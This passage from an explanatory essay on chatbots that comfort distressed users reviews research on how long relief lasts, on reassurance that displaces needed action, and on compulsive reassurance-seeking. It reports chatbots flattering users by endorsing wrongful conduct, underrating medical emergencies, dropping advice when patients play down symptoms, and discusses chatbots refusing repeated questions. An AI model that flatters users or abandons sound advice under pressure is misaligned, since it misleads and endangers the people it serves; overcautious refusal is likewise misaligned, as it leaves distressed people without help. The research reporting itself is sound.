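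The average well-being of Kai's users rose clearly, from 54.9 to 61.4 on a 100-point scale, and was still 61.0 three months later, while the average for people on the waiting list fell from 53.0 to 49.3 over the whole period. This is the strongest evidence here that a chatbot's benefits can outlast a course of conversations.

There are reasons for caution. Only 64% of the students answered the three-month questionnaires, although a similar share dropped out of each group. All the outcomes were self-reported, and the students knew which kind of help they had received. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. The researchers describe the trial as preregistered, but the registration is dated a month after data collection began. Anxiety also rose as much in group therapy as on the waiting list, which is odd because therapy usually helps. The therapy groups had about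 20 students each, so Kai's advantage over group therapy is weak evidence of how it would compare with individual therapy.

The trial by Kuta and colleagues makes it less certain that therapy chatbots produce lasting benefits and general-purpose ones don't, because ordinary ChatGPT reduced depression about as much as the therapy chatbot did (by 0.44 standard deviations more than questionnaires alone). ChatGPT was running mainly on GPT-4o, the model that had no lasting effect in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. But Luettgau and colleagues compared one conversation with another, while Kuta and colleagues compared nine conversations over three weeks with none. These differences could explain much of the disagreement. Kuta and colleagues measured depression only at the end of the three weeks, so it's unknown whether the improvement lasted.

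### When temporary relief is enough

Short-lived comfort from a chatbot isn't necessarily a failure, just as few people would call a painkiller a failure if their headache returned the next day. It depends on what the person was promised, what they give up for the comfort and what happens when they seek it repeatedly.

The widow wanted to get through the night, so a few hours of relief are enough for her. Eric Topol's demand for durable benefits does apply to Therabot and Kai, because their developers offer them as help for anxiety and depression. A company that advertised its companion app as a remedy for loneliness should likewise have to show that its customers are less lonely after months of use.

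Brief relief can also be real yet barely change scores on a monthly questionnaire. If a conversation makes someone feel better by *s* points for *t* hours of a 16-hour waking day, the average gain over the day is *s* × *t*/16 points. A lift of 10 points that lasted three hours would add about 1.9 points to the day's average. The extra lift that Kirk and colleagues found, 2.53 points, would add only about 0.5 if it also lasted three hours. If people's well-being scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 0.02 standard deviations. The trial's estimate for emotional health has a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so the trial could have missed a daily benefit of this size. Such a benefit would also be worth little to most people, though the lift could be much larger for someone as distressed as the widow.

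One drawback is the time it takes. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with it, which is reasonable for a treatment that works. That time would be poorly spent if it replaced sleep or dinner with a friend and the person felt no better by morning.

The comparison with painkillers is less reassuring when people seek relief repeatedly. A doctor would worry about a pill that worked a little less well each day while the patient became more reluctant to stop taking it. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this with relationship-seeking chatbots, which became less appealing over time even as people grew sadder about losing them. Developers who judge a chatbot by users' first reactions would therefore overestimate how much users will like it a month later.

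Relief might also make recovery easier. If people resist seeing an event differently while they are upset, as Rimé argues, a chatbot that calms the widow tonight could make her more willing to question her guilt tomorrow. None of these trials tested that sequence. A researcher could test it by comforting half the participants one day, giving all of them the same new perspective on an upsetting event the next day, and asking a month later how much the memory still hurts.

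## When feeling better stops people from doing what is needed

The woman with the lump has a reason to be frightened. Fear keeps her thinking about the lump when she would rather sleep, and it makes her want to do something about it, such as call a clinic in the morning. If a chatbot tells her "it's nothing," her fear fades and so does some of her urge to call, even though the lump is still there.

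Other unpleasant feelings can be useful in the same way. Guilt pushes people to apologize, anger pushes them to object to unfair treatment, and loneliness can push them to look for company. Displacement happens when comfort replaces something the person needed to do.

In *Reappraisal Reconsidered*, Ford and Troy (2019) review research on reappraisal, which means rethinking a situation so that it feels less bad. Some of the findings look like displacement. In an economic game, people who used reappraisal to calm their outrage accepted more unfair offers. In a risk-taking game, people who used it to reduce their fear made riskier choices. Outside the laboratory, people who play down a romantic partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

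Reappraisal closely resembles the new perspective that helped Nils and Rimé's viewers recover from an upsetting film. The relief from sympathy wears off within hours, so the push to act probably returns along with the bad feeling. Reappraisal might weaken both permanently. If a chatbot persuades the woman with the harsh manager that the manager treats everyone that way, she may sleep better all month and never fix the chart or file a complaint.

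Feelings are also unreliable signals of whether something needs to be done. People who check things compulsively feel alarmed when nothing is wrong. Comfort doesn't always stop people from acting either, since plenty of people pay their bills or see their doctor out of habit, however they feel. And if there is nothing to be done, comfort can't keep people from doing anything useful.

### Whether the person can change the situation

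The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman divided coping into two kinds. Problem-focused coping means trying to change the situation, for example by asking the immigration authority for more time. Emotion-focused coping means trying to change how the situation feels, for example by talking to a friend or thinking about it differently.

Most people under stress try both to solve the problem (problem-focused coping) and to manage how they feel about it (emotion-focused coping). In a study that Folkman and Lazarus published in 1980, 100 middle-aged people described 1,332 stressful episodes over a year, and 98% of the episodes involved both kinds of coping. People leaned toward problem-focused coping when they thought they could do something useful, and toward emotion-focused coping when they had to accept what had happened. *Flexible Emotion Regulation*, a review of later research,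 makes the more general point that how well a strategy works depends on the situation.

Allison Troy and her colleagues tested this for reappraisal in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation* (2013). They asked 170 people who had recently been through a stressful event about their stress and symptoms of depression. About a week later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, the same people watched sad film clips in a laboratory and tried to see them in a more positive light. The researchers measured how well each person did this.

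People who were better at reappraisal were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable, such as stress over an ailing spouse, but more depressed if it was controllable. Troy gives the example of someone in trouble at work for poor performance. If they see the situation as less serious, they may have less reason to improve.

That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The researchers measured skill at reappraisal and symptoms of depression, not whether anyone tackled the problem. They also measured the two only a week apart, so they couldn't show that one led to the other. Ford and Troy cite a later study that found the same pattern when people reported on their reappraisal in daily life. That makes a chance result less likely but doesn't establish the cause.

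Many situations are only partly controllable. A man whose wife is dying cannot stop her illness, but he can ask her doctors for better pain relief. Telling him "There's nothing more you can do" might comfort him about the illness but discourage him from asking.

### Calmer voters

Researchers can test for displacement more directly in politics, because upset voters can do something about what upsets them. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, studied 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. In six samples, people who used reappraisal more, or more successfully, generally took or planned less political action, such as protesting, donating and volunteering. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.21, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. It shrank to −0.16 after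 adjusting for how liberal people were.

People who care less about politics might find it easier to calm down and also be less likely to protest. To get around this problem, Ford and colleagues ran experiments on two of the samples, of about 300 people each. Everyone watched a short film about Donald Trump's first 100 days as president. The researchers asked half to rethink what they saw, for instance by telling themselves it would look like a blip in 20 years, and the other half to let themselves feel whatever they felt. Everyone then rated their emotions and listed the political action they planned for the rest of the year.

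| Experiment | Group | Negative emotion (1 to 7) | Planned political action (0 to 88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reappraisal | 3.71 | 16.5 |
| First | Control | 4.22 | 14.9 |
| Second | Reappraisal | 3.93 | 16.9 |
| Second | Control | 4.43 | 16.6 |

Reappraisal made people feel better, but it did not make them plan less. The calmer groups planned slightly more, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

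Ford and colleagues still argue for an indirect effect, because reappraisal reduced negative emotion and people with less negative emotion planned less action. They suggest that something else offset this effect, perhaps some people's resentment at being told how to feel. They could be right, but the link between emotion and action is a correlation. Strong partisans may be both more upset and more active, in which case calming them might not make them less active.

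Later research gives displacement somewhat more support. Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026), in *Political Is Personal*, followed 1,188 people through the 2024 US election. Those who managed their emotions successfully felt better but had weaker intentions to act. An abstract posted by Ethical Psychology (2020) describes a project that found a similar trade-off in people's daily diaries, and the researchers' later experiments supported a causal link.

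But people in the diaries who successfully accepted their emotions, without trying to change them, had better daily well-being and were no less politically active. If the same is true of fear about a lump, it may be safer for a chatbot to write "anyone would be frightened by that" than "there's nothing to be frightened of."

### Telling people they were right

People are often bad at talking themselves out of a feeling. Ford and Troy report that in laboratory studies, between a third and a half of participants felt worse when they tried to reappraise a situation than when they responded naturally. A chatbot can reappraise the situation for them, and probably more fluently.

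The man who asked for help with an apology to his partner then admitted that he does this every time. His guilt is a good reason to send the apology. Ford and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had reasoned away their guilt then made more unfair offers to others. A chatbot might have a similar effect if it told the man his outburst was understandable given his stress.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested replies like this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know that. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers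 had set up to approve or disapprove.

People who received approval were surer that they had been right and less willing to apologize, make the first move or change their behavior. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined disputes, and 10% lower (about half a point on a 7-point scale) in the one with real conflicts. In their messages to the other person, 75% of people apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Yet people rated the approving replies as better and were more inclined to come back for advice after receiving them.

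Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies pushing people to apologize. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those apologies may not have been owed. The main outcomes did not include how guilty or calm people felt. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they may have worked mostly by changing what people believed about the quarrel rather than by making them feel relieved.

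In one experiment, the researchers also made the reply either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on people's willingness to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style won't fix the problem. The result also suggests that warmth doesn't cause it. A chatbot could probably be kind to the guilty man without making him less likely to apologize to his partner, as long as it didn't tell him he had done nothing wrong.

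Chatbots have often endorsed behavior that other people judged to be wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models endorsed the writer's behavior 51% of the time. Those models, which included GPT-4o, are much less advanced than today's.

### When a chatbot plays down symptoms

Many people consult a chatbot before they decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a study of how chatbots advise patients, cites a KFF poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. *CARE-Bench* also cites a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which found that questions about personal symptoms and emotional health increased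 in the evening, when most clinics are closed.

Sometimes a chatbot gives false reassurance because it has too little information. In *Study finds AI symptom checkers could dangerously mislead patients*, the journalist Amelia Jones describes a trial in which researchers from Oxford and elsewhere gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios written by doctors. Some used a chatbot to decide what to do, and a control group used other sources. The control group did no worse than the chatbot users, of whom only 43% chose the right next step (KIOS, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

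In one scenario involving a life-threatening condition, a user described "the worst headache I've ever had," and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. Another user given the same scenario left out that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying home. A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was.

Chatbots have also given reassuring advice when they had the important facts. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested it on 60 scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and varied details such as whether someone played down the symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that it did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but treated more than half of all the emergencies as less urgent than physicians had judged them.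 In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

*CARE-Bench* reports that ChatGPT Health underrated 51.6% of the emergencies but also overrated 64.8% of the problems people could have treated at home, so it was not simply too soothing.

OpenAI told KIOS that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports this objection. It tested six leading models on the four emergency scenarios behind the headline result. The models underrated 17% of the emergencies in the original answer format and 50% when they could answer in their own words. However, all the free-form answers counted as misses advised getting care the same day, and most were provisional plans that depended on what the patient wrote next. Same-day care is poor advice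 for someone who needs an ambulance, but it is a different mistake from telling them to stay home.

A different weakness is closer to the problem of the woman with the lump, who hopes to hear that she doesn't need to go. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots on simulated patients, some of whom played down their symptoms after being advised to get care. These patients wrote that the bleeding was "literally just a tiny amount," that it had nearly stopped, or that they didn't want to waste a trip. The chatbots often dropped their advice, even though none of this was important new medical information.

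The chatbot's version for Kenya initially maintained its advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After the developers revised it, the versions built on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, a medical model, did so every time. The weakness therefore seems fixable, at least with simulated patients.

These tests can't show how many people stay home because a chatbot calmed them. People may ignore bad advice, and those who can't easily see a doctor may have no better source of advice. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told KIOS that he encourages patients to use these tools because their advice is substantially better than nothing.

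Delay is most dangerous when someone is thinking of suicide, because there may be no second chance to help. ChatGPT Health is supposed to direct people at high risk to the 988 crisis line, but researchers at Mount Sinai found that it did so more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they planned to harm themselves. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots failed to recommend immediate assessment in 5.5% of trials involving psychiatric emergencies. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of milder problems, which is usually the better mistake. Kind words may keep a person in crisis talking, but that person also needs a crisis line or somebody who can be with them.

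### Working out when comfort costs too much

We can calculate when reassurance does the woman with the lump more harm than good. Let *c* be the value to her of feeling calmer, *d* the amount by which reassurance lowers her chance of seeing a doctor promptly, *q* the chance that she has a serious disease, and *L* the harm the delay does her if she has one.

Reassurance harms her only if it keeps her from the doctor and she also has the disease, so its average cost is *d* × *q* × *L*. Comfort alone is worth giving only if

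*c* > *d* × *q* × *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *c* is 1, *q* is 0.02 (1 lump in 50) and *L* is 500, so that a delayed diagnosis is as bad as 500 calmer evenings are good. Then *q* × *L* is 10, so the reassurance is harmful if it lowers her chance of seeing a doctor by more than 10 percentage points, for example from 80% to 69%.

If 1,000 women with lumps got the same reassurance, and it lowered their chance of seeing a doctor by 15 percentage points, 3 of the 20 who have a serious disease would delay because of it. Those 3 would lose 1,500 units in total, more than the 1,000 units of comfort that all the women would gain. Yet nearly all the women could truthfully say that the chatbot had calmed them and done them no harm.

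The limit depends heavily on how bad a delayed diagnosis is and how likely a lump is to be serious. If a delayed diagnosis were as bad as 5,000 calmer evenings are good (*L* = 5,000), reassurance would be harmful after a drop of only 1 point. If *L* stayed at 500 but 1 lump in 10 were serious, the limit would be 2 points.

*d* is the most uncertain number, because none of these studies measured it for a medical symptom. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval lowered the share of people who apologized or admitted fault by 25 percentage points. A lump is very different from a quarrel, but that result at least makes a drop of more than 10 points believable.

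How long the relief lasts also matters. If the woman's fear returns at breakfast and she calls the clinic then, she has delayed the call by one night and *L* is close to zero. If she gets the same reassurance every night for three months, *L* could be very large.

The calculation so far ignores the downsides of seeing a doctor, such as the fee, a day off work and perhaps a frightening test. If these add up to *k*, the condition becomes *c* > *d* × (*q* × *L* − *k*). With *k* equal to 2, the limit for the lump rises from 10 points to 12.5. For a symptom that is serious only once in 500 times, with the same *L*, *q* × *L* is 1, which is less than *k*. On average, a chatbot that calms the person and keeps them home has then helped them, which is why overrating minor problems also counts as an error.

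Where nothing can be done, *L* is zero and any comfort is worth giving. Grief may lead the widow to search for something she could have done differently, but there is no remedy that calming her could delay.

### When calming someone helps them act

Fear can also keep people away from the doctor. *Patients' help-seeking experiences and delay in cancer presentation* (Smith, Pope and Botha, 2005) reviewed 32 studies of how people with cancer came to seek help, and found that fear was one of the main reasons for delay. Some people were afraid of cancer itself, and others of embarrassing themselves in front of a doctor.

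Whether comfort makes people less likely to act depends on what they fear. Ford and colleagues point out that worry about a Trump presidency could push people to act, while worry about the consequences of their own protest could hold them back. The woman with the lump may likewise fear both the lump and the appointment. A chatbot that described what happens at the clinic could reduce her fear of the appointment and make her more likely to go. In the calculation, *d* would then be negative, and the comfort would have a benefit beyond making her feel better.

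People also need to know exactly what to do. In a 1965 experiment, Leventhal, Singer and Jones gave Yale students booklets that urged them to get a tetanus shot. Some students also got a campus map with the health center marked, its opening hours and suggestions for fitting in a visit. About 28% of them got the shot, compared with 3% of those who got only the booklet. Making the booklet more frightening had little effect on how many went. The groups were small, but the result suggests that someone who is already worried needs a time and a place more than a stronger warning.

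A chatbot can offer comfort and a next step in the same reply. The table compares four replies to the woman with the lump, using the earlier values for *q* and *L* and invented values for everything else.

| Reply | Comfort | Change in chance of a prompt visit | Effect on health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's nothing" | 1.0 | −15 points | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sympathy only | 0.6 | None | 0 | 0.6 |
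| "See a doctor" only | 0 | +5 points | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sympathy and a next step | 0.7 | +5 points | +0.5 | 1.2 |

The combined reply is less soothing than the flat denial but has by far the best total. It would have a higher total than sympathy alone even if it didn't change the chance of a visit, because a plan can also be calming.

Researchers have tested parts of this approach. Feng's students said they would be more likely to act on advice that followed emotional support, though they were only imagining the conversation. Cheng and colleagues' results on tone suggest that a reply can be warm without weakening an unwelcome message. *SIM-UT* found that developers can get a chatbot to stand by its advice. But none of these studies checked whether a frightened person booked an appointment.

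The chatbot might begin by agreeing with the woman that finding a lump is frightening, especially late at night when she can't call anyone. It could then urge her to see a doctor and offer to help her write down what to tell the clinic when it opens. She might answer that it's probably hormonal and she'd feel silly wasting the doctor's time. The chatbot can agree that it may well be harmless, tell her that doctors see women about harmless lumps all the time, and ask whether she could call tomorrow morning.

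## Reassurance that has to be repeated

The woman with the lump sees a doctor, who scans it and finds a harmless cyst. That evening she asks the chatbot whether scans ever mistake a cancer for a cyst. It tells her, accurately, that this is very rare, and she feels better. Half an hour later she asks whether the doctor might have scanned the wrong spot. By midnight she has asked ten questions. Each answer was kind and true, and each calmed her, but she is still awake and asking more.

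She needed to act on her fear before the scan, but now she needs to stop checking. She is so unlikely to be seriously ill that a visit is no longer worthwhile by the break-even calculation. Many people have an evening like this after a fright and feel fine within days. The worry and checking can go on for years in people with health anxiety, which is a persistent fear of illness that good test results don't settle, or with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts, called obsessions, and try to relieve the distress with compulsions, such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance. About 2.3% of people in the United States have OCD at some point in their lives.

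### How the loop works

A doubt makes the woman anxious, so she asks a question, and the answer relieves her. The relief makes her more likely to ask the next time she has a doubt. She soon has one, since no answer can rule out every possibility.

Psychologists call this negative reinforcement: a behavior becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal, not to a bad result. Drivers learn the same way when they start buckling up to silence the car's chime.

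Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed 20 people who sought reassurance excessively, 10 with OCD and 10 with health anxiety. Everyone with OCD said reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. People in both groups said the doubts quickly came back. One patient would leave the doctor's office relieved, then immediately think of something else to ask.

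In exposure and response prevention, the main psychological treatment for OCD, people practice tolerating doubt. A man who fears that his stove will burn the house down might look at it once, leave for work, and not go back or ask anyone about it. He expects a fire but comes home to an undamaged house. According to a leading theory, his old fear remains, but he gains a competing memory of having been safe without checking again. If he had asked a chatbot on the way to work, he might have credited its answer for his safety.

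In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) call the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this learning requires "therapeutic friction". Relatives often provide it without meaning to, because they hesitate, get tired and go to bed. A chatbot can answer within seconds, address the exact fear, and repeat the reassurance as often as the person asks. A person who answered this way would cause the same problem. But the argument rests on the similarity between chatbots and obliging relatives, and Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning.

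### A month of helpful answers

In this example, with invented numbers, the woman's anxiety starts at 40 out of 100 on the first evening. Between seven and midnight she asks a question every half hour, ten in all. Each answer lowers her anxiety by 20 points, and it climbs steadily back over the next half hour, so it averages 30 for the evening. But each question also strengthens her habit of doubting and asking, which adds 0.1 points to her starting level on every later evening, or 1 point for all ten questions.

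| Evening | Starting anxiety | Average with ten questions | Average if she never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 11 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 21 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 | 69 | 59 | 40 |

She could truthfully rate all 300 answers as helpful, even though her anxiety averages 44.5 over the month and would have averaged 40 if she had never asked. She is better off asking for the first ten evenings, which would encourage her to continue.

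She can't notice a rise of 0.1 points, but it affects every later evening. A question on the first evening lowers that evening's average by 1 point and raises the average of each of the other 29 evenings by 0.1 points, a total of 2.9.

Nobody has measured the real size of that small rise. If it were 0.05 points, her anxiety would average about 37 over the month, which is better than not asking, though she would still be worse off by the last evening. The example also assumes that her anxiety would stay at 40 if she didn't ask, but it might well rise at first and then fall.

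### The evidence about chatbots

Most of the evidence that chatbots reinforce this loop is qualitative. It shows how some people describe their use of chatbots, but doesn't measure whether the chatbots harmed them.

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analyzed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for OCD. In 35 of them, people described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that a teacher would falsely accuse them of using it. In 31, people described compulsions that involved AI, mostly asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions. Many of those who used AI for reassurance knew it was a compulsion and asked how to stop. One person had started asking ChatGPT the questions they used to pester friends with, and the friends thought the person was better because the questions had stopped.

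One person, however, wrote that AI reassurance always got them out of a spiral. The posts can't show how common either experience is. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and coded them alone, and the posters reported their own diagnoses.

Shame may be one reason people take such questions to a machine. In an article for the International OCD Foundation, Jordan Karr, a psychologist who treats OCD, describes two studies by Carly Parsons, Lynn Alden and colleagues. The first, from 2022, suggested that people seek reassurance online about as much as from other people. In the second, from 2025, people were more likely to turn to others when they wanted emotional support, and to the internet when they felt ashamed or feared judgment. Karr gives no sample sizes, and the first study came out before chatbots were in wide use.

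*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the *Journal of Participatory Medicine*, reports interviews with 24 adults who said they had OCD. They worried about privacy and accuracy, and many valued the reassurance of a human clinician. The researchers note that OCD itself may have shaped that preference. The interviews took place in 2024 and covered digital health technology in general. They included only one set question about AI, so they provide little evidence about compulsive use of AI.

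The loop can also occur without OCD. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a woman in her mid-20s with generalized anxiety and depression who asked ChatGPT how her emails sounded, what her boyfriend's texts meant and whether graduate schools would accept her. She told it not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked, "Are you just saying that?" She felt more confident in the short term after using it, but over time she became less confident in her own judgment. Armstrong cautions that a single case cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change.

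Elias Aboujaoude, who runs an OCD clinic at Stanford, told CrisisTalk that it had recently become clearer that chatbots may be reinforcing some patients' anxiety. But a clinic mostly sees people who are already struggling, and anxiety may be driving the heavy use. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* includes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health.

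### How models answer

The closest thing to an experiment on models is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026). Wang gave four models 360 prompts based on Reddit posts by people seeking reassurance, then used one of the four, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each reply was more certain than the facts allowed, pointed out that the person was seeking reassurance, or prolonged the discussion.

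| Model | Too certain | Named the pattern | Prolonged the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 20% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 38% | 69% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 98% | 19% | 3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96% | 23% | 1% |

One reply from GPT-5.4 did all three. It told a 21-year-old who was terrified of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that thinking about the disease could not cause it. It then explained that reassurance helps only for a moment before health anxiety makes a person want more, and ended by offering to go through the person's symptoms. The judge counted the first statement as excessive certainty, although it is true. This suggests that some of the figures in the first column include firm answers that were correct.

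GPT-5.4 graded its own replies along with the others, and human annotators checked the selection of posts but not the grades. These models are no longer the most advanced. More importantly, each model replied to each prompt only once, so the results don't show whether a model becomes firmer, gives in or notices the repetition when the same person asks for the tenth time.

One difficulty is deciding what a good reply would be. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) includes a test case about a teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment. She asks for reassurance, but says it helps for "maybe twelve minutes". On a measure of holding back advice, GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 and GPT-5 scored 4.5. GPT-4.1's reply was warm and encouraged her to keep repeating "kind, true things" to herself. That respects her request, but it may also prolong her need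 for repeated reassurance.

### What a system would need to remember

"Could the scan have missed something?" is a sensible question from someone who has just left the clinic, but asking it for the fortieth time may be a compulsion. Neither an AI system nor a human rater can tell the two apart from a single exchange.

A chatbot would need a history covering days or weeks to recognize the loop. It would have to identify the same fear in different words, since "Did they scan the right spot?" and "Can cysts hide tumors?" may express the same doubt. It would also need to know how soon the question came back, what a doctor had already said, and whether anything had changed. Even a complete record of its conversations with the woman would not include questions she asked her husband or another chatbot.

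People sometimes have good reasons to ask repeatedly, so counting questions isn't enough to identify reassurance-seeking. Someone learning to manage diabetes may ask about blood sugar every day on a doctor's instructions. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at when the person stops. Someone using AI for a task stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right.

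*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT over three years during panic attacks, makes a similar distinction between seeking reassurance and following a care plan. It proposes judging chatbots partly by whether people stop checking and whether the same worry returns later. Unlike the woman's ratings, these measures would show the problem in the invented example.

### Limits, naming the pattern and standing instructions

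Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer repeated questions, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. One person in the Reddit sample reported that ChatGPT had already stopped answering their reassurance questions. Another said that AI had encouraged their compulsions.

Therapists usually introduce limits gradually. Zaboski and colleagues propose that a patient begin with one question and no rephrasing, then make small decisions before consulting the AI, and later make them without it. Karr has clients set a timer for five minutes when they feel the urge to ask, and lengthen the delay over time. Patients may take their questions to a search engine or a relative instead, so the plan has to cover those too. It should also allow useful help, such as drafting an email, because losing that would give the patient a new problem. Nobody has yet tested these proposals for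 AI use.

A chatbot can also point out the pattern and offer a different kind of comfort. Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguish reassurance, which aims to make a person more certain that they are safe, from support, which helps them cope with distress. After the tenth question, a chatbot might say that they have already discussed this several times, that another answer probably won't settle it, and that it can help her get through the next half hour without one. She may not see this as help, though. Seven of the 10 people with health anxiety could not think of a time they had sought support for it, and five of those seven saw no difference between support and reassurance.

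In *Position*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots on 21 questions based on the worries of two people who have or had OCD. They argue that overcautious replies can also feed anxiety. For example, if a chatbot told the woman to keep a close eye on her cyst, it would give her something new to check.

Some patients give their chatbot standing instructions. Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, a therapist's guide, offers wording that ChatGPT suggested. The user tells the chatbot that they have OCD and asks it not to give "reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates", but to redirect such questions toward their treatment.

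The chatbot may stop following these instructions, and a distressed person can avoid them by opening a new session. Zaboski and colleagues also warn that testing whether the reassurance blocker still works can become a compulsion. A blanket ban on probabilities could be dangerous if the woman later found a different lump and needed to know how soon to have it examined. A safer instruction would make an exception for new symptoms.

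### Privacy, false alarms and refusing someone in distress

A company can notice repetition over weeks only if it keeps a record of someone's most shameful fears, and that record could itself cause anxiety. One person in Barkhuff's sample found it helpful to confess to ChatGPT, then panicked on realizing that the conversations weren't private and that it was too late to delete them. Guo and colleagues strongly oppose giving AI companies details of a person's mental health, and instead want chatbots to avoid overcaution with all users. That protects privacy, but a chatbot with no record of earlier conversations can still give the same sensible answer every night for a month without detecting the repetition.

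False alarms are hard to avoid because most worried people aren't caught in a loop. Suppose 200 of 10,000 worried users were, and a system correctly flagged 80% of them, or 160 people. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 9,800, it would flag 490 ordinary worriers, about three-quarters of everyone flagged. They could lose reassurance that helps them. Guo and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which checking symptoms online made people with high health anxiety more anxious but relieved people with low health anxiety. A gentle remark about repetition would do the 490 little harm, but refusing to answer could do much more, especially if one of them had a new symptom.

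Refusing reassurance can also be cruel. All 20 people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said they usually became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance, and one described feeling "completely abandoned". Most kept asking or found someone else to ask. One person in Barkhuff's sample had turned to AI because they were afraid they might hurt themselves without reassurance. A chatbot that treated such a request as only a compulsion could miss a crisis.

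When therapists withhold reassurance, the patient has agreed to the plan and knows why it will hurt. A chatbot that imposes the same rule on a stranger has no such agreement. Limits that patients write for themselves, ideally with a therapist and while calm, are therefore easier to justify than a limit that a company applies to everyone. Instead of refusing other users, a chatbot can answer the question once, say when it has nothing new to add, and keep talking with them about their fear.

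## Companionship and grief support

Comfort is most clearly the goal when people turn to a chatbot for companionship or support in grief, as a widow might at three in the morning, so there is usually no missed deadline or clinic visit to worry about. But the chatbot might displace time with other people.

### Loneliness as a signal

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. People can feel it in a crowded office, and some people who live alone rarely do. John Cacioppo, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, compared it to hunger, which pushes people to find food before they starve. He argued that loneliness evolved to push people back toward others, because early humans who stayed isolated were less likely to survive.

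If Cacioppo was right that loneliness prompts people to seek company, as hunger prompts them to eat, it matters how a chatbot makes someone less lonely. If talking to it meets the need for company, little is lost when the urge to call a friend fades. If it only dulls the feeling, the person still lacks company and is now less inclined to look for it. The conversation might also steady someone enough to make the call. Asking the person how they felt ten minutes later wouldn't show which of these had happened.

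Loneliness can also fail to make people seek company. Cacioppo and his colleague Louise Hawkley argued that people who have been lonely for a long time become quick to see signs of rejection, which makes them hold back from the company they want. Easing their loneliness might do them more good than it would do someone who only needs encouragement to see other people.

### Comparing a chatbot with a person

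In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and rate their loneliness before and after. One of the activities was doing nothing, which meant sitting alone with no device or pet.

| Activity | Loneliness before (0 to 100) | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
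| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

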